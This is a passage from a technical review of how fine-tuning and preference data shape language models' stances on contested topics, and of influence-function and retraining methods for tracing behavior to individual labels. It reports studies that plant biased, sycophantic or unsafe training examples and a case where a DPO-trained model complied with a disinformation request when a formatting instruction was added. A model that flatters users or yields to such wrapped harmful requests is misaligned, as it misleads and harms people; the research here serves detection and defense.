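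Other PRISM features also describe how a response handles a question rather than which side it takes. In 20% of pairs, the responses differ in whether they decline to give opinions on controversial topics, and declining lowers a response's chance of winning by 14 points. In 23% of pairs, they differ in whether they assert a definite opinion, which lowers the chance by 8 points. A neutral, non-partisan tone raises it by 9. Annotators apparently wanted the model to engage with the question without picking a side. Training on labels like these might turn refusals into balanced answers. That would matter to users, but it wouldn't change the measured stance, because GPT-4o classifies both as neutral.

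This method is suited to common differences. A typical pair has about four active features out of 32, so a disagreement over migration that appears in only one pair in a thousand would almost never get its own feature.

How developers produce the responses also affects how those responses differ. For the Community Alignment dataset, researchers asked one model for four responses with "diverse values". Movva and colleagues found that these responses differ in content, such as whether they bring up social justice. PRISM's responses, which different models generated independently, differ more in tone and in willingness to answer.

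In Community Alignment, responses that emphasize environmental sustainability win 34 points less often, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the center or on the left. The reason is probably not political. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. They warn that a reward model could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability in general, including on questions where it is relevant. If so, labels on unrelated subjects would have shifted the model's stance on environmental policy.

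The most direct measure of the value gap comes from Bhatia and colleagues. They picked out data whose text resembled the V-PRISM questions, estimated stances with GPT-4o, and calculated the distance between the two responses in a pair:

$$g = \sqrt{\sum_{s}\big(p_s(x,y_w) - p_s(x,y_l)\big)^2}.$$

As before, $p_s(x,y)$ is the probability that response $y$ takes position $s$. The gap is 0 if both responses have the same stance probabilities and about 1.41 if one certainly supports and the other certainly opposes. If two responses have support probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, with the remaining probability on neutral, the gap is about 0.14.

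Most gaps in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF were very small, and most pairs differed mainly in length, tone and writing style. Bhatia and colleagues chart the gaps but don't report how many pairs cover each topic or what share of pairs exceeds any threshold. If UltraFeedback resembles OLMo 2's DPO set, it probably has at most a few dozen pairs whose responses really disagree about immigration.

### Fine-tuning moves stances early

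Bhatia and colleagues also trained models to see when stances change. They ran SFT on four base models, the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, using one of two datasets each time. WildChat contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, and they used 255,751 of the English ones. Alpaca contains instructions and responses written by an older OpenAI model, and they used 46,801 of these.

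They saved copies of each model during training and calculated two quantities. *Drift magnitude* is the change in the share of answers that take position $s$, from the start $t$ to the end $t'$ of a training stage:

$$M_s = v_s(t') - v_s(t).$$

*Drift time* is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the share enters the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest value it reaches. A drift time of 0.1 means that this took a tenth of the stage's steps.

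On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutral share by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. SFT on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, where 72.3% of the WildChat examples that resembled the test questions were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

Even this "early" shift was seen only after about 69,000 conversations, or nine percent of three passes through WildChat. That is more than the number of pairs in the UltraFeedback version that the researchers used later. The shift could have come sooner, because they saved a copy of the model only every 500 steps, out of roughly 6,000.

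It is also unclear which conversations caused the shift. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals, probably because GPT-3.5 wrote the responses and often declined such questions. The model may have become neutral on immigration because it learned to refuse sensitive questions in general. Testing this would require retraining the model without the conversations about immigration, which Bhatia and colleagues did not do.

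### Ordinary preference data moves them less

Next, the researchers trained the SFT models on 60,908 pairs from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. They used three algorithms: DPO; proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and includes a fixed target margin between the two responses.

They then built a third dataset to test whether small value gaps explained the results. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 V-PRISM topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had a Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing response to each. The supporting response always won in one version of the dataset and always lost in the other. The table compares the changes in stance after UltraFeedback with those after the synthetic data, using the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

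| Topic and algorithm | UltraFeedback: support / neutral / oppose | Synthetic, support wins: change in support | Synthetic, opposition wins: change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, PPO | +0.05 / −0.05 / +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Abortion, DPO | +0.07 / −0.13 / +0.06 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| Abortion, SimPO | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, PPO | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
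| Immigration, DPO | +0.02 / −0.12 / +0.10 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| Immigration, SimPO | +0.18 / −0.17 / −0.01 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Climate action, PPO | +0.20 / −0.18 / −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Climate action, DPO | +0.01 / −0.10 / +0.10 | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| Climate action, SimPO | +0.27 / −0.24 / −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.02 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of ordinary preference data as "minimal to no value drift". That is roughly right for abortion, where most of the changes are close to the 9-point margin of error. But support for climate action rose by 0.27 under SimPO and 0.20 under PPO, which isn't minimal compared with the 0.38 that SFT produced on immigration. It would be fairer to say that preference data caused less drift than SFT.

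In the UltraFeedback column, the neutral share also fell on all three topics under all three algorithms. UltraFeedback rewards helpful answers, and the models had learned to refuse from the WildChat conversations, so preference training may have reversed some of the refusing. If so, the stance on immigration moved because of thousands of labels about helpfulness, and the few labels about immigration hardly mattered. This is still a guess, and testing it would require retraining without the topic's labels.

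### What the synthetic test can and can't explain

DPO can override what SFT established. DPO on the synthetic pairs made the same Llama model either support abortion far more or oppose it far more, depending only on which response the labels favored. The share of neutral answers fell by about 0.85 in both versions, so the SFT model must have been neutral at least 85% of the time.

Feedback labels don't shift a model's stance equally on every topic or in both directions. Labels that favored supportive responses raised support by only 0.20 on democracy and elections, and support fell by 0.07 on the topic of racism. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model moved 0.56 toward supporting immigration but only 0.16 toward opposing it.

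The researchers plausibly attribute the large shifts under DPO to the wide value gap, but their synthetic dataset also differs from UltraFeedback in that every pair concerns one of the 11 topics. Each topic has about 860 prompts on average, or about 9% of the data, which is roughly a hundred times migration's share of OLMo 2's DPO set. The shifts could come from the wide gaps, the concentration of on-topic labels, or both. A more informative test would mix 50 wide-gap pairs about immigration into 60,000 ordinary ones.

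On immigration and climate, PPO and SimPO both raised support at least as much with UltraFeedback as with the synthetic pairs that favored support, so a wide gap can't be the whole explanation. The UltraFeedback runs were also about six times as long, which gave small effects more time to build up.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between the algorithms to their formulas. For PPO they point to the penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and in a separate test a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. But they also used a learning rate, which scales the size of each training update, 20 times as high for DPO as for the other two ($10^{-5}$ versus $5\times10^{-7}$). Some of DPO's apparent effect on stances could come from that setting.

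The paper's tables for the models trained with SFT on Alpaca give identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen, on every topic and to the last digit, though the drift times differ. At least one of the tables must be wrong. They include shifts of up to 0.54 under PPO, which would contradict the finding that PPO barely moves stances.

The paper also states that a smaller $\beta$ in DPO keeps the model closer to its reference, but a smaller $\beta$ usually lets the model move further away. A developer who followed the paper's description to protect a stance would lower $\beta$ when they should raise it.

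### Which stage to search first

A much larger test also points to SFT. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, trained them only on Gemini's SFT data, and compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two groups were very similar in how often they made the wrong choice in ethical dilemmas, refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones or cheated on programming tasks.

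None of those tests measured a stance on a contested question, and Google DeepMind warns against assuming that the results hold for other model families. The comparison also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because each group had gone through both.

Even if a trait comes from SFT, the responsible examples may be hard to isolate. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, from the same Google DeepMind team, reports that removing SFT examples with visibly undesirable behavior often works surprisingly poorly. Removing every SFT example about immigration might likewise leave the model's stance on it unchanged.

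The evidence that pretraining sets a model's stances is mostly correlational. Ceron and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with 239 policy statements, in many wordings, and compared the answers with the stances in the training data. Across the eight policies, the stances of the Olmo 3 base model correlated with those in the main pretraining data at 0.92, those of the SFT model with the SFT data at 0.96, and those of the DPO model with the DPO data at 0.93. Because the correlations were already this high before DPO, the last one alone doesn't show that the DPO data set the stances.

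These correlations can't show which training stage produced the model's stances, because the datasets lean the same way on every policy. In the published counts, the balance of support and opposition in the DPO documents has a correlation of about 0.99 with the balance in the main pretraining set. A model that had learned all its stances in pretraining would therefore match the DPO data almost as well.

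Before any SFT or DPO, Olmo 3 already leaned the same way as its later versions on all eight policies, though on two of them the lean was too weak to rule out chance. On one policy, law and order, Olmo 3's DPO data had a significantly stronger stance than its SFT data and its main pretraining data, but the model's own stance stayed weak even after DPO. Still, researchers have found other value changes in Olmo 3 after DPO, so preference labels can't be ruled out as a cause of its stances.

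For a model trained on ordinary data, SFT examples are probably the better place to start looking for the source of a stance. The evidence is decent for small models but thin for large ones, where the best comparison concerns safety behavior rather than political or moral positions. Pretraining probably supplies much of the initial direction, but its data is harder to search and repeating it is much more expensive.

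Preference labels should be examined first if developers deliberately collected responses with opposing values, as in the synthetic test, or if the stance changed between the SFT model and the final one. Anyone with access to both models can check for such a change before examining any labels. The labeled examples that caused it may not mention the topic, so a search for the word "immigration" could miss most of them.

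## Estimating the effect of each label with influence functions

A keyword search finds the labels that mention immigration, but those may not be the labels that changed the stance. Retraining the model once without each label would measure each one's effect directly, but a dataset of 60,000 labels would take 60,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the results of all 60,000 runs from one trained model. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study outliers, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled them up to language models with 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

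### From one reweighted pair to a score

Let $z_1,\dots,z_N$ be the preference pairs and $\ell(z,\theta)$ the loss on one pair, from either DPO or a reward model. Assume that training finds the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss. Now give one pair $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and train again:

$$\theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta).$$

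Setting $\epsilon=1/N$ adds a second copy of the pair, and $\epsilon=-1/N$ deletes it. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\ell\big(z_i,\theta^*(\epsilon)\big)+\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta\ell\big(z,\theta^*(\epsilon)\big)=0.$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. At $\epsilon=0$, that derivative gives

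$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}+\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\theta^*)=0.$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around $\theta^*$. Solving for $d\theta^*/d\epsilon$ shows how the parameters respond to the extra weight. If $f(\theta)$ is a number that measures the stance, the chain rule then gives the influence of the pair on the stance:

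$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\theta^*).$$

A positive score means that extra weight on the pair would raise $f$. Deleting the pair should change $f$ by about $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, write the score out for DPO. With the Hessian kept in, and with $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the winning and losing responses, it becomes

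$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\;\nabla_\theta f^\top H^{-1}\,(g_w-g_l).$$

A label therefore scores high if the model hasn't already learned it by a wide margin $m$ and the difference between its two responses points in a direction that changes the stance. A pair with almost no value gap can still score high if its difference in style points in that direction.

The same formula can estimate the effect of reversing a label, because reversing it is the same as deleting the pair and adding it back with the two responses swapped. The weights $\sigma(-m)$ and $\sigma(m)$ add up to 1, so they drop out and the estimated change is $-\tfrac{\beta}{N}\nabla_\theta f^\top H^{-1}(g_w-g_l)$. Reversing a label has twice the estimated effect of deleting it at a margin of 0 and about 55 times the effect at a margin of 4, so the labels most worth deleting can be very different from those most worth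 reversing.

### Making a stance differentiable

The stance $v_s$ from V-PRISM won't serve directly as $f$, because a gradient can't pass through sampled text and GPT-4o's classification of it. A researcher can estimate the gradient anyway, by weighting the log-probability gradient of each sampled answer by its classification, but that takes many samples. A simpler substitute is to fix a supporting answer $y_x^+$ and an opposing answer $y_x^-$ to each question and measure the gap between their log-probabilities:

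$$f(\theta)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_x^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_x^-\mid x)\big].$$

A rise of 0.7 in $f$ means that the supporting answers have become about twice as likely relative to the opposing ones. This gap doesn't include neutral answers, so explaining a shift from neutral to supportive requires a second gap that compares supporting answers with neutral ones.

The choice of answers matters a lot. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model to respond to one nonsense word with another, so that the cause of the behavior was known. The target's gradient aligned with the behavior's gradient in all three training runs when the target was the nonsense word as it appeared in the model's own responses (cosines of 0.11 to 0.30), but not when the target had the word at the very start of the reply (cosines of −0.11 to 0). For a stance, this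 suggests using supporting and opposing answers that the model itself wrote.

### A case small enough to check by hand

In the earlier example, 33 of the 60 immigration labels favor the supportive answer and 27 favor the neutral one. Suppose the model has a single parameter $\theta$, the supportive answer's score minus the neutral answer's, and the stance is $f=\theta$. The average loss is lowest where $\sigma(\theta)=33/60=0.55$, which gives $\theta^*=\log(33/27)\approx0.201$.

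The loss gradient is $-\sigma(-\theta^*)=-0.45$ for a supportive label and $+0.55$ for a neutral one, and the Hessian is $0.55\times0.45=0.2475$. A supportive label therefore has a score of $0.45/0.2475\approx1.82$, so deleting it should lower the lead by $1.82/60\approx0.030$. Deleting a neutral label should raise the lead by about 0.037. Reversing a supportive label removes it and adds a neutral one, which lowers the lead by $0.030+0.037=0.067$.

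In this model the exact answers are easy to compute, since the lead is always the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts.

| Change to the 60 labels | Estimated lead | Exact lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Delete 1 supportive label | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Reverse 4 supportive labels | −0.069 | −0.067 |
| Delete 7 supportive labels | −0.011 | −0.038 |
| Delete 30 supportive labels | −0.708 | −2.197 |

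The estimate is almost perfect for one label and still has the right sign for seven, but for 30 labels it captures well under half of the change.

### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Researchers approximate the product $\nabla_\theta f^\top H^{-1}$ once per stance and then take its dot product with the gradient of each label, so they don't need a separate inverse-Hessian product for every label. Approximating that one product and computing a gradient for every label still take a lot of computation.

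Grosse and colleagues approximate the inverse Hessian with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). The method treats the network's layers as independent. Within each layer, it builds the curvature from two much smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its exact block of the Hessian has about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries, while the two smaller matrices have about 17 million each. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along each main direction and adds a damping constant $\lambda$ so that the inverse exists.

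Another option is to train fewer weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so researchers only need gradients for the added weights. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) uses about 1.2 million added weights and the conjugate gradient method, which approximates the product with the inverse Hessian step by step, without constructing the matrix. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses DataInf, an approximation that replaces the inverse with dot products between gradients. The paper also compresses each gradient from 160 MB to 256 KB, which cuts storage for 100,000 pairs from 16 TB to about 26 GB.

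Gradient similarity goes further and replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, so a label's score is the dot product or cosine between its gradient and that of the stance. This can change whether a stance appears to rest on a few labels. Suppose the lead on immigration is $a+b$, where $a$ is a general preference for commitment over hedging and $b$ is an adjustment for immigration. Besides the 60 immigration labels, 20,000 others affect only $a$, with the same 55% majority. If training can set $b$ freely, the 60 labels alone determine $a+b$, because $b$ adjusts to offset any change in $a$. With the full Hessian, the 20,000 labels correctly score zero. With gradient similarity, each scores half as much as an immigration label that won or lost the same way, and together they account for 99.4% of the absolute influence. Heavy damping has the same effect. Real training doesn't adjust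 $b$ freely, since it stops early and stays near the reference model, so the 20,000 labels' true influence is probably between these two results.

The methods that need the least computation don't use gradients of the model's parameters. They come from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the stance gradient with the gradient of a concept. A concept here is a direction $\mathbf{v}$ among the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. Researchers can find such a direction by contrasting, for example, supportive and opposing texts. Using a concept avoids tying the scores to the wording of particular answers, a common problem with ordinary influence functions, which often favor training examples that merely share words with the query.

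Kowal and colleagues show that two faster methods are rough approximations of Concept Influence. Dropping the Hessian, and then the terms that link activations to parameters, leaves a quantity roughly proportional to

$$\mathbf{v}^\top\big[\mathbf{a}(x,y)-\mathbf{a}(x,y')\big],$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ stands for the activations, $y$ for the training response and $y'$ for the response the model would have written itself. This is the projection difference. The vector filter omits $y'$ as well. Kowal and colleagues tested these on SFT data. The natural version for a preference pair would compare $\mathbf{a}(x,y_w)$ with $\mathbf{a}(x,y_l)$, which comes close to measuring the value gap. It would reveal what a label contains, but not whether training depended on it.

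| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | All gradients in the layers covered, two small matrices per layer | Estimated change in the stance | One decomposition per layer, then roughly a backward pass per stance (Grosse and colleagues) |
| Conjugate gradient with LoRA | Gradients of the added weights | Estimated change in the stance | One iterative solution per reference example (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias) |
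| DataInf with compression | Compressed gradients of the added weights | Estimated change in the stance | 11.1 hours for 100,000 pairs, then 92 seconds for the scores (Min and colleagues) |
| Gradient similarity | Gradients only | Alignment with the stance | Almost 10 hours for 5,000 pairs and a 1-billion-parameter model (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Concept Influence | Gradients, inverse Hessian, concept direction | Estimated change in the concept | 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples, plus the Hessian (Kowal and colleagues) |
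| Projection difference | Activations for two responses | Shift along the concept | 142 seconds per 1,000 examples |
| Vector filter | Activations for one response | Position along the concept | 57 seconds per 1,000 examples |

The last three rows come from one comparison, but the others come from different models and hardware. Zhang and colleagues call their scores "exact influence", although they had already replaced the Hessian with the identity matrix. Computing gradients for the 5,000 training pairs and 3,000 validation pairs took most of their 10 hours.

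Kowal and colleagues compared gradient-based and activation-based methods and found only limited agreement. The two gradient-based methods, ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence, had correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 on three of four datasets. Their scores also generally agreed less with the activation-based scores than the activation-based scores agreed with each other. Two auditors using different methods on the same model and labels could therefore reach quite different conclusions about which labels mattered.

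### What researchers have found in preference data

No published study appears to have scored preference labels by their effect on a model's stance on abortion or immigration. The closest studies are about how labelers judge and how a model's general behavior changes.

Min and colleagues planted biases in feedback labels and tried to detect them. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer response. In a second dataset, they flipped 4.17% of the labels to favor the more sycophantic response, which flattered or agreed with the user. They trained a reward model on each dataset and scored every label by its estimated effect on the loss over a reference set without the bias. The reference sets contained 2,629 pairs for length and 171 for sycophancy.

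The detector's AUC was 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, against about 0.6 for simpler statistical detectors. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. An AUC of 0.711 is less useful when the labels being sought are rare. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, finding half of the roughly 625 labels flipped for sycophancy means inspecting about 3,400 labels, about 9% of them flipped. Labels about a single contested question would be even rarer.

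The method also worked on real labels. People reviewed the 100 original HH-RLHF labels that most hurt performance on the reference set for length, and judged 47 to be wrong but 38 to be right. They judged 13 of 100 random labels to be wrong.

The results of such a search depend heavily on the reference set. Fifty pairs were enough for good detection, but the AUC fell to 0.620 when Min and colleagues took the pairs from another dataset. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which applies gradient dot products to PPO, also reports that noise in the reference set makes the scores less accurate. Most people would accept a set of good, concise answers as the reference for length bias, but there is no comparable set of correct answers about abortion. Labels that look biased when scored with one reference set would look helpful when scored with its opposite.

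In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tried to trace changes in models' behavior back to the training data. They trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, first with SFT and then with either PPO or DPO. The share of stereotyped statements the models agreed with rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8, mostly during SFT. Accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by 25% on average, again mostly because of SFT, while the models got better at recognizing immoral actions.

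To trace such changes to individual training examples, they paired a model's answers from before and after a training stage and used DataInf to score each example by its effect on that pair. For PPO they scored examples by their effect on the reward model instead, because the labels affect the language model only through it. They had trained all the weights, so they first had to approximate each model's weight changes with small LoRA matrices. Most of the examples they had picked by hand as likely causes had scores with the expected sign. But they didn't retrain any model without the high-scoring examples, so the scores remain plausible guesses about what caused the changes.

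Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries and used an influence function to rank the labels by their estimated effect on 100 validation pairs. Removing the worst 10% and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5%, which wasn't statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs. Gradient similarity was about as bad as random choice at finding harmful labels but better than the influence function at finding helpful ones. The two methods agreed closely on which labels were worst, but hardly more than chance on which were best.

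The labels with the highest influence scores aren't always the best to train on. Zhang and colleagues ran DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, sorted the pairs into three equal groups by score, and continued training on each group separately. Training on the lowest-scoring third made the model worse at predicting preferences in new pairs. Training on the highest-scoring third first lowered the loss on new pairs and then raised it, a sign of overfitting. The middle third worked best, so they proposed a "truncated" influence function that keeps only pairs with medium scores.

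They also argue that a pair that helps one model can harm another. The formula for DPO makes this likely, because both the margin $m$ and the gradients depend on the model as well as the pair. As evidence, they report that the pairs selected for five models overlapped only partly, with more overlap within a model family than between families. This evidence is indirect, since they didn't follow individual pairs from model to model. Still, a developer who finds the deciding set for one model has little reason to expect the same labels to decide its successor's stance.

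### Whether influence is concentrated

The obvious way to measure concentration is the share of total influence that the $k$ highest-scoring labels hold:

$$C_k=\frac{\sum_{i\in T_k}|\mathcal{I}_f(z_i)|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\mathcal{I}_f(z_i)|}.$$

Here $T_k$ contains the $k$ labels with the largest absolute scores. Absolute values are needed because, at an exact minimum, the loss gradients of all the pairs add up to zero, and so do their signed scores, whatever the model's stance. In the hand-worked case, the 33 supportive labels contribute $33\times0.0303=1$ to the lead and the 27 neutral ones contribute $27\times(-0.0370)=-1$.

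Even with absolute values, $C_k$ doesn't measure the size of the deciding set. In the 33–27 case, deleting 7 supportive labels reverses the majority, although those 7 account for only 11% of the absolute influence. If the split is 57 to 3, the three dissenting labels account for half of the absolute influence, because a label that conflicts with the rest keeps a large gradient. Deleting those three would only make the labels unanimous, and reversing the majority would require deleting 55 of the other 57 labels.

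The method of Broderick and colleagues is more useful. Applied here, it ranks the labels by influence score, which estimates each label's effect, and adds up the estimates from the top until they exceed the margin. The number of labels added is a candidate for the size of the deciding set.

Small estimation errors can also make influence look less concentrated than it is. Suppose 60 labels in a dataset of 60,000 are about immigration, and each of the other 59,940 has an estimated effect a thousandth as large as the average immigration label's. Those other labels would together account for about half of the total absolute influence, even if their scores were only noise.

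The evidence on real models is mixed. Grosse and colleagues found that a few pretraining texts had far more influence than most, but that the total influence was spread over many texts. Pretraining uses vastly more data than feedback training, however. Nautiyal reports that a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues found sycophancy spread so widely across a preference dataset that filtering it out meant removing much of the data.

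Kowal and colleagues found a more concentrated effect. A model they fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary code and code with security flaws scored about 1% on a measure of "evil" answers. Training on just the 10–20% of examples with the highest influence raised the score to around 10%, presumably because the rest of the data had been diluting or opposing their effect. But half of the mixture consisted of deliberately harmful examples, and even a tenth of that dataset is a much larger share than the one label in a thousand that might concern immigration.

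Li and colleagues divide each influence score by the largest absolute score and average the results. They take a small average as a typical sign that a few examples caused most of the change. For SFT and truthfulness in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the average was 0.021. One huge score would produce a small average, but so would thousands of large scores that cancel, so the average alone can't show whether a stance depends on five labels or on thousands with opposing effects.

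### Where the estimates fail

The derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum and that training reaches it. But many sets of parameters fit a neural network's data about equally well, and developers usually stop training early. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the scores as approximating the result of a local adjustment to the finished model, which puts more weight on one example and penalizes changes in the model's other predictions and in its parameters. They tested EK-FAC against the result of this adjustment, but not against training from scratch without the example. They expected it to miss large reorganizations inside the network.

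This is a serious gap for stances because Bhatia and colleagues saw them shift early in SFT. A label could push the model toward one side near the start of training and have almost no gradient by the end. If a network has memorized a label completely, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is close to zero. With heavy damping, the score is then also close to zero, even if removing the label would change the stance. One response is to sum gradient products from several points in training, as the TracIn method does.

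Adding up individual scores can also give the wrong estimate for deleting a whole group of labels. In the hand-worked case, the scores of all 60 immigration labels sum to zero, so the estimated effect of deleting all of them is zero. An estimate of zero is right for deleting a balanced half, which leaves the majority at 55%, but wrong for deleting all 60, because then nothing in the data determines the lead and the model falls back on whatever SFT or its general traits supply. An auditor would want to know whether the topic's labels are necessary as a group, and can't learn this from the sum of their scores.

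Influence scores for preference labels also hold the SFT model fixed. They can help compare on-topic labels with the rest of the preference data, but they still rank the preference labels even when the stance came from earlier training.

Every behavior has some highest-scoring example, including behaviors that no small group of examples caused. Nautiyal's experiment shows how easily a ranking can look meaningful. The standard methods found the training steps responsible for the planted behavior at more than four times the rate of chance. But a control that ranked steps by gradient size, with no information about the behavior, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best method in two of three training runs. For individual responses, one model's AUC fell from 0.624 to 0.526 with a fresh set of responses, so an apparent success became no better than guessing. These were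 reinforcement learning runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so DPO may be more stable, but running the same control for a stance takes little compute.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison of methods. In one test, the researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, trained models on the mixture, and measured how high each method ranked the unsafe examples. They then added safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.01.

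| Method | Ordinary data only | With look-alike safe data |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 |
| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| LESS (gradient similarity with LoRA) | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| WildGuard (a safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The second column is more relevant to contested questions because a label that favors immigration and one that opposes it share a topic, a vocabulary and often a prompt. They resemble each other at least as much as a harmful answer resembles a refusal. A classifier that reads the examples still had nearly all its accuracy, so it may help to sort the labels by stance with a language model before computing any influence scores.

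The ranking of methods changed with the task. When Jiao and colleagues traced false facts they had planted in the training data, gradient-based methods generally beat keyword search and roughly matched or beat activation similarity. For choosing fine-tuning data, LESS did no better on average than random selection and took 11 times as much computation. None of the tasks used preference pairs.

Near-perfect results on planted data are somewhat suspect for the same reason. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepT, a method that compares activations and their gradients. It scored between 0.997 and 1 at finding harmful examples among ordinary instructions, while classical influence functions scored between 0.09 and 0.22. But harmful requests look very different from ordinary ones, which makes the test easier. In DATE-LM, plain similarity of activations on an 8-billion-parameter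 model scored 0.989 in the easy version of the test and 0.585 when harmless look-alikes were added.

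## Removing, flipping and rewriting labels, then retraining

An influence score estimates what would happen if developers changed a label and trained the model again. The most direct check is to do exactly that. In a retraining test, researchers rank the training examples by how much each seems to contribute to a behavior, remove or alter the top $k$, and train again from the same starting model. They then do the same with $k$ random examples. For removals, the result is

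$$A_k = \overline{B}(D\setminus S_k) - \overline{B}(D\setminus R_k).$$

$B$ is the measured behavior, such as the share of supportive answers, and $D$ is the full dataset. $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ top-ranked examples, and $R_k$ is a set of $k$ random ones. The bars denote averages over several training runs with different random seeds, which set the order of the examples and other random details of training.

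*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) compares each altered run with two baselines. The first is training on unmodified data, which shows whether the behavior moved in the intended direction. The second applies the same change to random examples, which shows whether the ranking helped, since removing any large share of the data can weaken a behavior. The test works the same way whether the ranking comes from an influence function, a keyword search or a language model that reads the examples.

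### Thirty thousand pairs in OLMo 2

The clearest success concerns a behavior that nobody had planted. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 before and after DPO. (Goodfire is a company that studies how neural networks work internally.) The SFT model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. The DPO model also refused the plain request, but it tended to comply when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

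To find the labels behind this change, they generated 150 such requests. For each one, they took the SFT model's activations on the DPO model's compliant answer and subtracted its activations on the refusal. They averaged these differences to get a direction they call a probe. They then computed the difference in activations between the winner and the loser, winner minus loser, for each of the 378,000 preference pairs and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity with the probe. This is the preference-pair version of the projection difference described earlier.

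Removing the top 30,000 pairs and running DPO again cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%, measured on 120 requests from real chatbot conversations. Keeping those pairs but swapping their labels cut it by 78%, with a small loss on math problems. The responses came from 20 models, and leaving out the four most problematic models cut the rate by 84%. The probe, which cost $30, also beat a gradient-based ranking ($320) and a language model that rated toxicity ($500).

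In theory, swapping a label that the model hasn't yet learned has twice the effect of deleting it. The observed gain from swapping instead of deleting was much smaller, perhaps because deleting alone eliminated 63% of the harmful answers, so swapping could eliminate at most another 37 percentage points.

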